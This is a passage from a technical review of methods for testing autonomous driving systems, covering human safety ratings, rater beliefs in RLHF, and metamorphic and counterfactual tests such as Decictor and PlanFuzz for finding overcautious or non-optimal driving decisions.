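In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to rate the safety of simulated drives from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). The participants watched drives in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA, first on a screen and then through a virtual reality headset, both from outside the car and from the driver's seat. In each setting they rated one drive with obstacles and one without. The researchers compared the ratings with a common automatic check, which fails a car if it leaves its lane.

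People generally agreed with the check, rating the drives that passed as safer than those that failed. This fits an earlier finding by Jahangirova and others that ratings of driving quality correlate with measures of a car's position in its lane. But among the drives that failed, people rated those with obstacles much less safe than those without ($p = 3.5 \times 10^{-16}$), although the automatic record listed the same fault, leaving the lane, for both. Among the drives that passed, obstacles made no significant difference to the ratings. Birchler and colleagues also show a car that ran a red light and still passed, because it stayed in its lane.

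Participants rated CARLA drives as safer when they could control the car's speed with a keyboard while the software steered ($p = 0.013$). This could be a problem for using people as an oracle, because a rating may partly reflect how much control the rater feels they have. But the participants could also slow down before a hazard, so some of these drives may really have been safer. Using the headset made no significant difference ($p = 0.16$).

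These $p$-values probably look stronger than they should, because each participant gave many ratings and the researchers compared groups of ratings with a test that treats each one as independent. Most participants also came from academic computer science. For the parked van, the biggest limitation is that participants were asked to rate only safety, which gave them no reason to mark down a car that waits too long. One participant complained of "very slow driving", but in a written comment.

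### Several rated paths or one best action

Waymo's raters consider delay as well as safety. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 recorded 20-second driving segments chosen for rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. For each rated segment, raters first find the moment when the car has to make an important decision. A computer model generates up to 64 possible paths from there, and software narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12. The raters then pick three different paths, including at least one good one, and score each from 0 to 10.

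Every path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults. Xu, Lin and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible path.

These deductions also weigh excessive caution against danger. A car that brakes needlessly and then hesitates loses 2 points, the same as a car that has a near miss. Applied literally, the rules would give 8 points to a path whose only fault is a collision. The raters presumably score collisions lower than that, but a tester who relies on the scores should check.

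To score a new system, Xu, Lin and colleagues compare its planned position with the three rated paths after three and five seconds. Let $s$ be the raters' score for a path and $e$ the system's distance from it, divided by the permitted distance. Sideways and lengthwise distances have separate limits, and $e$ is the larger of the two ratios. The system receives

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(e-1,\;0)}$$

It keeps the best result from the three paths at each of the two times. The final score is the average of those two results, with a minimum of 4.

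At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the sideways limit after three seconds is one metre. A system that is 1.2 metres to the side of a path worth 10 points at that point gets $10 \times 0.1^{0.2}$, or 6.3. If it is within the limits after five seconds, it gets 10 for that time, and its final score is 8.2.

This method fixes the problem with lane choice. If raters give 10 points to stopping in either lane at the red light, car A gets 10 even though the human driver stayed on the left. But car B would also get 10, because it stops two metres too far forward and the lengthwise limit after five seconds is at least 3.6 metres at any speed. A tester can use the ratings to judge which manoeuvres are acceptable, but needs a separate collision check for how the car carries them out.

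A good path that is far from all three rated paths gets 4 points, the same as a terrible one. The raters could also see what the other road users did next, so their ratings may show the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found.

The ratings measure something that ADE misses. Among 19 systems that other teams submitted, WayNet had one of the best ADEs but a lower rating score than most. HMVLM had a worse ADE than many but ranked near the top on ratings.

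*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach and included a type of question that asks for the single best action in a scene. The benchmark has 6,650 multiple-choice questions about images from cars' front cameras, and it tests AI models that process both images and text. Two experienced drivers answered each question independently, and if they disagreed, a third person decided. The annotators were members of the research team, just as the *Decictor* researchers judged paths themselves.

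A single answer makes scoring easy but hides real disagreement. Suppose 60% of experienced drivers would go round a certain van and 40% would wait. If each annotator answers as they would drive, the official answer is "go" with probability

$$0.6^2 + 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.648$$

A second group of three annotators from the same population would therefore reach a different official answer from the first in about 46% of such scenes. A model could be marked wrong even when it agrees with most drivers.

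A still image also leaves out much of what a driver would use, such as whether the van has just stopped or how fast an oncoming car is approaching. GPT-4.1, an older model but the best of the eleven in the main comparison, chose the official answer to 57% of these questions, and some of its other answers may have been reasonable. Drive-P2D also has separate questions about whether a given action is safe. Their official answers are easier to defend because several actions can be safe at once.

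### What raters believe about the car

A rater who thinks the car drives badly may want it to wait when a car that drives better should go. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such beliefs change people's preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's choices between examples of its behaviour.

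The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One watched a video of a simulated car that obeyed the law, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car. Another watched a car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The control group watched neither video.

Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos, knowing that their answers were meant to improve a self-driving car. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time. One car drove faster, in a way that could end badly if it made a mistake, while the other was more cautious. In one pair, for example, one car stayed behind a slow vehicle and the other overtook it.

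Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight to leave 46 in each group. People who had seen the bad driver preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good one ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If there were no ties, a random person from the bad-driver group would prefer caution more than a random person from the good-driver group about 65% of the time. The control group did not differ significantly from either.

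Beliefs about the car's ability therefore seem to affect which action people prefer, at least when those beliefs differ widely. The result combines all the pairs, so it doesn't show that the videos changed preferences about overtaking in particular. The good driver's video also included a successful overtake, which may have made overtaking seem normal as well as making the car seem capable. The researchers analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence, so the effect on less certain judgements is unknown.

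The best action depends on the car's ability, so this influence isn't necessarily a bias. Dandekar and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated agent crossing a grid that had a goal and two cliffs. They varied how often the agent moved at random and how often simulated raters believed it did. When half of its choices were random, training on ratings that assumed a perfect agent gave an average result of −8.45, against −7.36 with accurate beliefs, because the agent learned to walk too close to the cliffs. When none of its choices were random, training on ratings that assumed half were random made the agent too cautious and cut the result from 7.92 to 3.47.

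When a tenth of the agent's choices were random, it did better with raters who believed it was perfect than with raters who had accurate beliefs about it. But accurate beliefs generally gave better results, which supports the researchers' advice to show raters a representative sample of the system's driving first. They warn that someone could instead pick misleading clips to get the ratings they want. For example, a manufacturer that showed only flawless overtakes might persuade raters to approve manoeuvres that its car can't perform reliably.

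### Raters who reward their own driving

A more basic objection to human ratings is that people may reward what they would do themselves. Skilled raters would then mark a car down for waiting at the van and average raters would mark it down for going, so the verdict would depend on who was on the panel. The belief study partly answers this objection, because people's preferences shifted with what they had seen of the car. But the shift was small, so each person's own driving style could still have a much larger influence.

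Waymo's list of deductions should reduce that influence because raters have to name a specific fault. Some of it will remain, because raters still have to decide which braking was unnecessary, and a nervous driver will call less braking unnecessary than a confident driver will.

If the tester accepts several answers, a car won't fail merely because it drives differently from the rater. At the van, both going and waiting could count as correct. But the accepted answers have to match the car's ability. If going is accepted only because skilled raters would do it safely, a car with slow reactions could pass by making a dangerous choice.

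Agreement statistics show how far a verdict depends on the choice of rater. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement between two raters, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two raters agree in 80% of scenes, and each says "wait" in 80% of them. They would agree in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of scenes by chance alone, so kappa is only 0.375, where 1 is perfect agreement. A low kappa is a reason not to treat either rater's answer as the truth. A high kappa does not prove that the raters are right, because two average drivers may agree and both be wrong about what a skilled driver should do.

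Choosing raters of known skill deals with the objection more directly, but it requires a measure of skill that doesn't depend on the ratings. Years of driving are a poor measure, since someone can drive badly for decades. A hazard perception test or an examiner's assessment would be better. If skilled and average raters agree that a car waited too long, the tester has good grounds to call the wait a mistake. If only the skilled raters say so, the tester needs to know whether the car could have made the manoeuvre as safely as they would have.

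None of the four rating studies was designed to compare skilled with average raters. Xu, Lin and colleagues used trained raters, and Tang, Wang and colleagues used experienced drivers. Birchler and colleagues and Dandekar and colleagues asked about driving experience but didn't separate the ratings by experience in their main results. To compare the two groups directly, researchers could show them the same recordings and ask what they would do themselves, then what a car with a stated reaction time and field of view should do. If the groups disagreed on the first question but agreed on the second, that would be good evidence that raters can set their own ability aside.

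## Conservative scenario design: changing only what should not matter

People can carefully study only a few simulated drives, not thousands, so Decictor, the tool that Cheng and colleagues used to test Apollo, starts from a seed scenario in which people have confirmed that the system takes the best path. It then adds, removes or changes traffic cones and vehicles while keeping them out of the car's way. If the car still arrives safely but takes a markedly different path, Decictor reports a non-optimal decision.

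Suppose a car drives straight along the left lane and everyone agrees that this is best. Decictor then puts a cone at the far edge of the right lane, and the car changes lanes twice. A tester can suspect a poor decision without working out the best path for the new scenario.

The system itself drove the path used for comparison, so the path can't require quicker reactions than the car has. This avoids part of the problem with human reference drivers and reduces the human work to a handful of drives. Cheng and colleagues chose the seeds by hand, ran each one several times and checked the paths with numerical analysis and expert judgement.

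The paper appeared as a draft in February 2024 and in final form at a software engineering conference in Ottawa in 2025. The two versions report different experiments and make different claims about what the changes leave intact.

### Robustness to harmless changes

Let $s$ be the seed scenario, $\tau(s)$ the path the car takes in it, and $\delta(s, P)$ the scenario after changes to a set $P$ of obstacles and road users. The changes must leave the original path available. Let $\epsilon$ be true when two paths count as the same. The system meets the standard if

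$$\forall P \subseteq \mathbb{P}: \quad \epsilon\big(\tau(s),\, \tau(\delta(s, P))\big) = \text{True}$$

where $\mathbb{P}$ contains every obstacle and road user that could appear. The draft calls this a metamorphic relation, while the final paper presents it as robustness. Researchers use that word in a similar way for image classifiers, which should still recognise a dog after a few pixels change. Pixels are easier to work with, because moving a cone by 20 centimetres may make no difference to a driver or may close a gap.

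Passing any number of tests can't prove that a system is robust, though a single counterexample can prove that it isn't. Many simpler tests assume this kind of robustness. In an example from *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), a car follows another at a safe distance, and testers may infer that extra vehicles in other lanes won't affect the result. In simulated tests, AI driving agents don't consistently behave this way.

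A robust system can still drive badly. A car that ignored everyone else on the road would pass every Decictor test, since the additions never get in its way. Testers therefore also need scenarios in which the car should change its plan, which *ExceptionDrive* (2026) creates by editing recorded scenes. The best of seven planners changed its plan as the added hazard required in only 21% of cases. The planner whose path changed most was not the safest, so a change of path does not show that a planner reacted well.

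### Where a new vehicle may go

Decictor builds the route of a new vehicle one step at a time. It first works out the area $R(y_t)$ that the vehicle could reach from its position $y_t$ within the next $\Delta t$ seconds, given its top speed and steering. It then removes the area that an existing road user $p$ sweeps through during the same time:

$$R_p(s, t, \Delta t) = R(y_t) \setminus R^{p}(s_t, s_{t+\Delta t})$$

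The next position has to be acceptable with respect to everyone already in the scenario, including the ego vehicle:

$$R(s, t, \Delta t) = \bigcap_{p} R_p(s, t, \Delta t)$$

Decictor picks a random point in this area and repeats the process. If the area is empty, it skips that vehicle. It protects other road users in the same way as the ego vehicle, because a new van that made one of them brake could indirectly affect the ego vehicle.

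The time step $\Delta t$ controls how much room the new vehicle must leave. If the ego vehicle travels at 10 metres per second, a two-second step rules out a strip of road 20 metres long. With a step of zero, Decictor rules out only the space the ego vehicle occupies at that instant. It could then place a vehicle two metres ahead of the front bumper, a point the ego vehicle would reach a fifth of a second later.

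The formula has a small gap because it controls only where the new vehicle is at the end of each step, so a motorcycle could cross the strip during a step. Under the draft's text, the vehicle must not enter the strip at any point during the step, but the set subtraction alone doesn't prevent this.

### How the search works

In the draft, Decictor randomly adds a road user or removes one that it added earlier. It never removes anything that was in the seed, since that could create a better path than the confirmed one. The final version also has a change operation, which alters a road user. Removal matters because adding road users without removing any eventually stops the car from finishing. In the draft's experiments, Decictor made 46.0 reports when it could add and remove road users, and 27.2 when it could only add them.

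The search runs as follows:

1. It begins with four copies of the seed.
2. It mutates each copy and runs the new scenarios in the simulator.
3. It sets aside any run in which the car fails to complete the task.
4. It reports any run in which the path differs markedly from the reference, judged by which squares of a grid the two paths cover.
5. It pools the remaining new scenarios with the old ones, keeps the four with the highest scores and returns to step 2.

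The score favours scenarios in which the car is already starting to behave differently. Its first part is the average distance from each point $p_i$ on the new path to the nearest point on the old one:

$$f_p(s, s') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{p \in \tau(s)} \lVert p_i - p \rVert$$

If a new path has five points that are 0, 0, 1, 3.5 and 3.5 metres from the old path, $f_p$ is 1.6 metres. Decictor adds this to a second part, $f_b$, which uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy to measure how much the car's speeds, accelerations and headings differ from before. If the car brakes slightly for a new vehicle but stays on its old path, $f_p$ is zero, but $f_b$ shows that the vehicle had some effect, and another mutation may push the car off its path.

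The path score and the behaviour score each increased the number of reports Decictor made. In the draft, it made 19.7 reports when it chose scenarios at random, 30.7 with the path score alone, 31.2 with the behaviour score alone and 46.0 with both.

The draft is inconsistent about the reference path. Its text compares each new scenario with the seed, but its pseudocode compares it with the scenario it was mutated from. Following the pseudocode would let the path drift a little with each generation, until Decictor was preserving a path that nobody had confirmed. A tester who reuses Decictor should always compare with the seed.

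### What the time step does

In the final experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 on six seeds, with ten four-hour runs. Decictor averaged 63.9 reports across the six seeds, compared with 35.4 for the best competing method. Of Decictor's mutated scenarios, 97.9% were valid, meaning the original path could still be driven. Without the constraint on where new road users may go, only 69.2% were valid.

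The comparison was not entirely fair, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge for the draft's version of the experiment, where three of the five competing methods were designed to find safety violations. The strongest competing method, a random search that used Decictor's constraint, produced 19.7 reports, against 5.4 for a random search without the constraint, so the constraint accounts for a good part of Decictor's success.

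One flaw in Apollo can produce many reports, so the number of reports can exceed the number of separate faults. In the draft, Decictor took about 78 seconds per scenario, which allows roughly 185 scenarios in four hours. With 11.5 reports per seed, about one scenario in 16 led to a report. This rate doesn't measure how often Apollo would make poor decisions on a real road, because Decictor deliberately searches for scenarios that cause them.

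| Time step | Valid scenarios | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 77.2% | 45.3 |
| 2 seconds | 97.9% | 63.9 |
| Longer | More | Fewer |

Moving from zero to two seconds raised the share of valid scenarios by about a quarter and the number of reports by about two-fifths. Beyond two seconds, the added vehicles stay so far from the car that they influence its decisions less.

The drop in reports at longer time steps has two possible explanations. Decictor may be missing real faults because the scenarios have become too easy. Or some of the reports at two seconds may be false alarms, in which a vehicle came close enough to give a good driver a reason to change course. We can't tell which explanation is right from the number of reports alone. If people reviewed samples from several time steps and judged a growing share to be real faults as the step increased, that would support the second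 explanation.

### Why the old path may no longer be best

Cheng and colleagues check whether a mutated scenario is valid by replaying the seed path in it and seeing whether the car completes its task. A successful replay shows that the path is still possible, but the test depends on the path still being the best one.

The difference is easy to state in terms of cost. Let $m$ be the amount by which the old path beats the best alternative in the seed scenario. If the changes raise the cost of the old path by $h$ and the cost of the alternative by $h'$, the old path remains the best only if

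$$h - h' \le m$$

The replay doesn't measure any of these three quantities. People who confirm a seed should therefore judge how much better its path is than the next best, and prefer seeds where the difference is large. In the draft, all the reviewers accepted every report from the lane-following seed, perhaps because a car in a clear lane has little reason to leave it.

The premise can fail when a gap is narrow. The final paper considers a car 2.1 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide, with an obstacle at each edge. If the obstacles don't protrude into the lane, a centred car has 70 centimetres to spare on each side. Cheng and colleagues use a safe distance of 50 centimetres, so they would expect the car to go through. If each obstacle protruded 25 centimetres into the lane, the margin would be 45 centimetres, and they would expect the car not to go through.

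In the parked-van example, with invented numbers, a detour through the next lane takes four extra seconds and carries almost no risk. Driving through the gap at full speed has a collision probability of 0.0000004 for the skilled driver and 0.000001 for the average one. If a collision counts as 5,000,000 seconds of delay, the expected delay from going through is 2 seconds for the skilled driver and 5 seconds for the average driver, so the skilled driver should go through and the average driver should take the detour. Before the obstacles appeared, both should have gone straight on.

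The average driver could also slow down. If that takes two seconds and cuts the collision probability to 0.0000002, the total cost is 3, and the old path is best again. Decictor would accept the slower drive because it compares paths, not speeds. A detour around a passable gap is therefore a fault more often than the first calculation suggests, but not always, since avoiding the gap may be the better choice at any practical speed for a car with slow reactions or imprecise steering.

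Real driving systems also differ in how they handle gaps like this. Wan and colleagues found that Apollo 5.0 uses a 0.4-metre buffer, which would fit easily on both sides, but Autoware keeps 1.2 metres from every obstacle. Wan and colleagues marked out a lane 3.5 metres wide in a car park, put out a cardboard box and a rubbish bin, and drove a car along the lane manually. When they fed the recorded sensor data to Autoware, it decided to stop in every frame.

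#### Two obstacles are not the same as one plus one

Each obstacle in the gap may be harmless alone. With only the left one, the car can move over and leave up to 1.4 metres of clearance. With both, it can't leave more than 70 centimetres on each side. A driver who wants 80 centimetres would stay in the lane with either obstacle alone but not with both.

In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call a planner insertion-stable if objects that would not change its action individually can't change it together either. The paper is about which parts of a camera image a car should examine in detail, but the definition also applies to testing the car's decisions. An emergency braking system is insertion-stable if it calculates the braking needed for each object and applies the largest amount, but a planner that adds up the amounts may not be.

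The driver who wants 80 centimetres isn't insertion-stable, at least in the choice between staying in the lane and leaving it. Decictor adds road users one at a time, so a series of harmless additions can end in a scenario where the detour is sensible. The search makes this more likely because it selects for the largest differences in behaviour, and so tends to produce crowded scenarios where the old path is barely possible and a good driver might leave it too.

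#### What went wrong in Apollo

The draft explains one report from each of its four seeds.

| What Decictor added | What Apollo got wrong | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| A slow vehicle far ahead on the car's path, which moves away in time | Predicted that it would stay there | Abandoned a lane change and took a less efficient path |
| Two obstacles on the lane boundaries near a junction exit | Judged the lane impassable | Left the junction by an outer lane |
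| Five obstacles off the car's path | Misjudged where it was safe to drive | Changed lanes four times |
| A slow vehicle that never crosses the car's path | Predicted that it would change lanes | Took a worse path to its destination |

The third case is the most convincing, since it is hard to see why any driver would change lanes four times to avoid obstacles that weren't in the way. The second is a version of the narrow gap, and whether it is a fault depends on how much width remained.

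The first case raises the problem of hindsight again. The replay shows that the slow vehicle moved away in time, but Apollo had to decide before that happened. Apollo predicted badly only if the vehicle's motion had already made its departure clear when Apollo decided.

#### From "ensures" to "unlikely"

The draft says that Decictor's mutation "ensures" that the original optimal path is unaffected. The final paper uses the weaker word "unlikely".

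The change was necessary because even in the draft, 1.9% of Decictor's scenarios failed the replay check, so the mutation did not ensure that the old path remained possible, let alone best. "Unlikely" is more accurate but doesn't specify how unlikely. The 97.9% in the final paper doesn't measure this either, because it counts the narrow gap as valid for every driver who could get through. A tester can defend a Decictor report as evidence that the system's decision changed without an obvious reason, but someone still has to check for a less obvious one.

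### Rules about when a car should keep going

PlanFuzz, the tool that Wan and colleagues built to find excessive caution, also adds objects that shouldn't matter, but it demands less of the car. Its planning invariants each have three parts: a driving situation, conditions that the added objects must meet, and the behaviour that should continue. For a car following its lane, with $O$ as the set of objects around it, the rule is

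$$\text{every } x \in O \text{ meets its condition} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the car does not stop}$$

The condition depends on the type of object:

- A static obstacle must be completely off the road. If $l_p$ is the sideways distance from the centre of the nearest lane to a corner $p$ of the obstacle, and $W$ is the width of the lane, then $|l_p| > W/2$ for every corner.
- A vehicle must either follow the car at a safe distance without going faster, or stay in a different lane.
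- A pedestrian must be off the road. If the pedestrian is walking, the whole predicted path must stay off the road and lead away from the lane.

Wan and colleagues wrote eight such rules, based on common driving norms such as those in a driver's handbook. They cover lane following on two types of road, changing lanes, passing a blockage by borrowing the opposite lane, crossing three types of junction, and parking. PlanFuzz places objects at random, then moves any that break a rule's conditions to a permitted position. Without this correction, it found the same nine faults but took about 3.6 times as long on average.

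A car is too cautious under these rules if it makes an emergency stop, stops permanently or gives up a turn or lane change that its route requires. Slowing down beside a cardboard box is acceptable. In one of the faults, at a junction with stop signs, Apollo treated bicycles parked off the road as traffic that had arrived first and waited indefinitely for them to go.

Most PlanFuzz verdicts rest only on the premise that driving on is better than never moving again, which is safer than Decictor's premise that the old path remains better than every alternative. Wan and colleagues checked the faults by hand and found no false alarms.

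The verdicts about emergency stops are less certain. In one case, Apollo braked hard for a pedestrian who was leaving the junction. A person walking away can turn round, so a careful driver might well slow down, even if an emergency stop was too much. The conditions also apply to each object separately, so two boxes can each meet them but together leave only a narrow gap.

Wan and colleagues attributed eight of the nine faults to overly cautious settings or logic and one to a likely programming error. They warn against simply reducing the safety margins, which engineers may have tuned to prevent collisions. They suggest adjusting the margins to the situation instead, such as by requiring less room at lower speeds.

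The rule for borrowing a lane applies directly to the parked van. If the opposite lane is clear and any other objects meet their conditions, the car should pull out and pass. PlanFuzz can flag a car that never passes, but it has no limit on how long the car may wait first, so it would not flag a delay of forty seconds.

Decictor would also miss that delay because it compares only the paths taken, and a car that waits behind the van before passing it takes the same path as one that passes at once. If the car never passes the van, Decictor sets the run aside as a failed task. Cheng and colleagues say in the draft that their relation mainly catches inefficient paths, and they planned to extend it to speed and acceleration.

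### Seeds that nobody has confirmed

Confirming seeds by hand limits how many situations a tester can cover, and newer tools reduce that work. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026), which shares its first author with Decictor, describes a common platform for testing 12 driving systems in the CARLA simulator. The platform can generate seed scenarios automatically after a tester specifies a town, a number of seeds and a range of route lengths, such as 50 to 200 metres.

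Automatic seeds are not enough for Decictor's kind of test. If the car takes a needless detour in an unconfirmed seed and drives straight on after a mutation, the tool would report the better decision as the fault. Automatic seeds are fine for finding collisions, since a collision is a fault whatever the car did in the seed.

Developers can also compare two versions of the same system. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for scenario changes that make one version break an expected relation much more severely than the other. The search starts from scenarios based on recorded operation and penalises those that stray far from it. A developer can use it to check whether an update made the car react more to irrelevant traffic, without knowing the best path.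 As with two separate planners, the comparison misses mistakes that both versions share.

*AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the expert who writes the relations with language models, which turned 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules into statements with a fixed form. For example, if a car is approaching an intersection and the tool adds a red light, the car should slow down. This provides many relations quickly, each based on a written rule. It works best for changes that should affect the car under the law. Like other legal minimums, a traffic code usually doesn't specify whether a car should have driven between two cones or gone around them.

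## Showing that a better decision was available

Where traffic law leaves the choice open, a tester can still show that a car chose badly by finding one alternative that was clearly better. Researchers in AI planning have built tests on this idea, mostly for puzzles and simple games.

They test policies. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that picks an action in every state. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy*, objected to earlier tests that blamed a policy for any failure, even one that nothing could have prevented. They count a state $s$ as a fault only if

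$$|V^\pi(s) - V^*(s)| > 0$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the result that policy $\pi$ achieves from $s$, and $V^*(s)$ is the best result that any policy could achieve. If a trip takes an ADS 55 seconds and 38 were possible, the gap is 17 seconds.

The gap covers everything that happens after $s$, so the car may act well at $s$ and make its mistake two junctions later. Steinmetz and colleagues chose this definition because a policy can fail even if each of its actions, taken alone, belongs to some optimal plan. For example, a car stuck behind a van could prepare to pass on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, and never pass.

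Testers rarely know $V^*$, so they look for ways to detect a gap without it.

### What an easier scene proves

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) compares how well a policy does in a state and in an easier one. A good policy should do at least as well in the easier state, so a policy that does worse there made a poor decision somewhere.

Suppose an ADS takes 40 seconds to finish a trip with an obstacle on the road. The tester removes the obstacle, and the trip takes 55 seconds. If the removal can't make the task harder, the best possible time without the obstacle is 40 seconds or less, so the car lost at least

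$$55 - 40 = 15 \text{ seconds}$$

It may have lost more, because nobody has shown that 40 seconds was a good time. Comparing times also requires the two drives to be equally safe. If the car saved time on the first trip by squeezing past a cyclist, the slower trip may have been better, so the tester should compare the trips overall, counting risk as well as time.

This test, unlike Decictor, lets the car change its path as long as the result is no worse. Eniser and colleagues measured the effect of allowing this in a two-lane highway game, where a neural network steers past cars that never change speed or lane. They made scenes easier by removing a car ahead and harder by adding one at a safe distance. The game is simple enough to calculate exactly which crashes were avoidable. With the game's random events fixed, there were 79.8 avoidable crashes on average, and the easier-state rule found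 71.2 of them. A rule requiring the same action in both scenes found only 40.3, not counting its false alarms.

Fixing the random events means that these verdicts rely on hindsight. Eniser and colleagues therefore also ran the policy 50 times from each state and compared crash rates, which identified 553.2 faults out of 588.7. This figure is less reliable because the crash rates are noisy and the method compared each state with up to 500 harder ones. Suppose the car crashes in 5 of 50 runs from a state where no driver could get the crash rate below 10%. In 50 runs from a second state with the same true rate, the car would crash four times or fewer about 43% of the time. After a few such comparisons, the method would probably report a fault that doesn't exist. Eniser and colleagues leave a proper statistical test to future work.

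### Finding easier scenes automatically

Eniser and colleagues decided by hand which changes make a scene easier. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, get this information from a formal description of the task:

1. A program splits the variables that describe a state into small groups. One group might hold the position of a truck, another the location of a parcel.
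2. For each group, it calculates a guaranteed limit on how much the cost of reaching the goal can differ between one set of values and another.
3. To compare two whole states, it adds up the limits for all the groups.

The total, $D(s,t)$, is the least by which state $t$ is cheaper than state $s$:

$$D(s,t) \le V^*(s) - V^*(t)$$

If $c$ is the policy's actual cost, $t$ is a fault whenever

$$c(s) - c(t) < D(s,t)$$

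In the example, suppose the program can guarantee that removing the obstacle saves at least 3 seconds. The best time without the obstacle is then at most 37 seconds, so the car lost at least 18 seconds.

$D$ can also be negative, which lets a tester compare in the other direction. Suppose a car can always get around a row of cones by adding 5 seconds or less to its trip. If the trip takes 40 seconds without the cones and 52 with them, the car could have finished the second trip at least 7 seconds sooner.

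Eisenhut and colleagues first tried changing one variable at a time and running the policy on up to ten altered states. On one standard planning task, this flagged 11.0% of the states, while all their methods together flagged 84.1%. A second method, which stores the lowest known cost for each state and uses $D$ to calculate limits for related states, worked better. In five of nine tasks, combining it with a search for better plans found more faults than using either alone.

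The program needs a complete list of variables, actions and effects. Nobody has such a list for how human drivers react when a car pulls out, so on a busy road a person still has to decide which scene is easier.

### When removing a car makes the trip harder

Removing a traffic cone almost never makes a trip harder, but removing a car can, because other drivers were responding to it. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, and a slow lorry is holding back a line of cars. The ego vehicle turns in the gap ahead of the lorry and finishes its trip in 40 seconds. Without the lorry, the cars arrive sooner and leave no gap until all of them have passed. The best possible trip may then take 55 seconds, so treating the extra 15 seconds as evidence of a poor decision would be a false alarm. Li and colleagues similarly note that heavier traffic isn't always riskier, because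 it can slow everyone down.

They also give a condition that ensures one scene is easier than another when the ego vehicle has to give way as it crosses or joins another road. The tester fixes the other vehicles' movements in advance. At every moment, the approaching vehicle must be no closer to the point where the routes meet, and no faster, in the easier scene than in the harder scene. Any vehicle ahead of the ego vehicle must be at least as far along, and no slower. Every safe drive in the harder scene is then also safe in the easier one.

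Treating the other vehicles' movements as fixed is fair here because those vehicles have priority and don't have to react. The assumption is much weaker at the parked van, where an oncoming driver might slow down to let the car through.

The comparison can expose needless caution as well as crashes. In 12.7% of Li and colleagues' test cases for merging at a yield sign, Apollo waited when it could have gone safely. In another test, an AI-based system called LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When Li and colleagues added a second car 45 metres away, LMDrive waited for both to pass, even though the second car was behind the first and could not have blocked the earlier merge.

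A tester who isn't sure whether a removal made the task easier can replay the original 40-second drive in the new scene. If the car still arrives safely in 40 seconds, the tester has an example of a better drive and no longer has to assume that the removal made the task easier. In the lorry example, the replay would end in a crash or a near miss, and the tester would withdraw the report.

### Collisions that another setting avoids

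When a test ends in a crash, evaluators also need evidence that the autonomous vehicle could have made a better decision. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of the test generator AV-Fuzzer in which other vehicles were responsible for 151 of 192 collisions.

One solution is to run the same software in the same scenario with different settings. Calò, Arcaini and colleagues searched for avoidable collisions in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. According to the testing survey by Tang and colleagues, they define a collision as avoidable if another configuration of the ADS avoids it in the same scenario. These settings can include the weights in a path planner. *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* (2019) describes a planner whose designer sets one or more weights for each aspect of a path, according to how much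 that aspect should matter. If the car crashes when comfort has a high weight but not when it has a low one, the crash was avoidable.

Calò and colleagues compared two ways of searching for avoidable collisions. One finds a collision first and then looks for a setting that avoids it, while the other searches for both at once. The combined search found more of them. The two-step search sometimes found none, because its first step can produce crashes so severe that no setting avoids them.

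If the car avoids the crash under a different setting, that is useful evidence that it was capable of a better outcome. But it may have avoided the crash by luck. A car set to drive slightly slower might reach a junction two seconds later, after the other car has gone. In another scenario, the same delay could put it in a car's path. A tester should run both settings in many variations of the scenario before concluding that the original setting was at fault.

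The definition also requires "the same scenario", which can mean that the other vehicles repeat fixed movements or react to the ego vehicle. If they react, the crash may disappear only because a simulated driver gave way. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) used simulated drivers with varied behavior to look for avoidable crashes at intersections. An alternative that works with timid, ordinary and aggressive drivers is much stronger evidence that a better decision was available than one that works only with drivers who give way.

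Whether the tester finds a better decision also depends on how far back they start looking. A crash may be unavoidable two seconds before impact because of a poor decision made three seconds earlier. In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues generate a set of possible paths and identify the safe ones from different starting times, which can show when the last chance to avoid a crash passed.

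*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate collisions, relies on a quicker rule. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly beforehand, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or more space ahead than

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5 \text{ metres}$$

with braking $a$ of 6.5 m/s². At 15 metres per second, this distance is 18.8 metres. The formula includes no reaction time, and a system that took one second to respond would need another 15 metres. The rule also assumes that nobody else moves into the free space. By this measure, 39.8% of the collisions were avoidable when CARLA's built-in autopilot drove, and 84.1% when a learned system did. Nobody drove the alternatives, so the rule can help to sort crashes for review but can't prove that the car had a way out.

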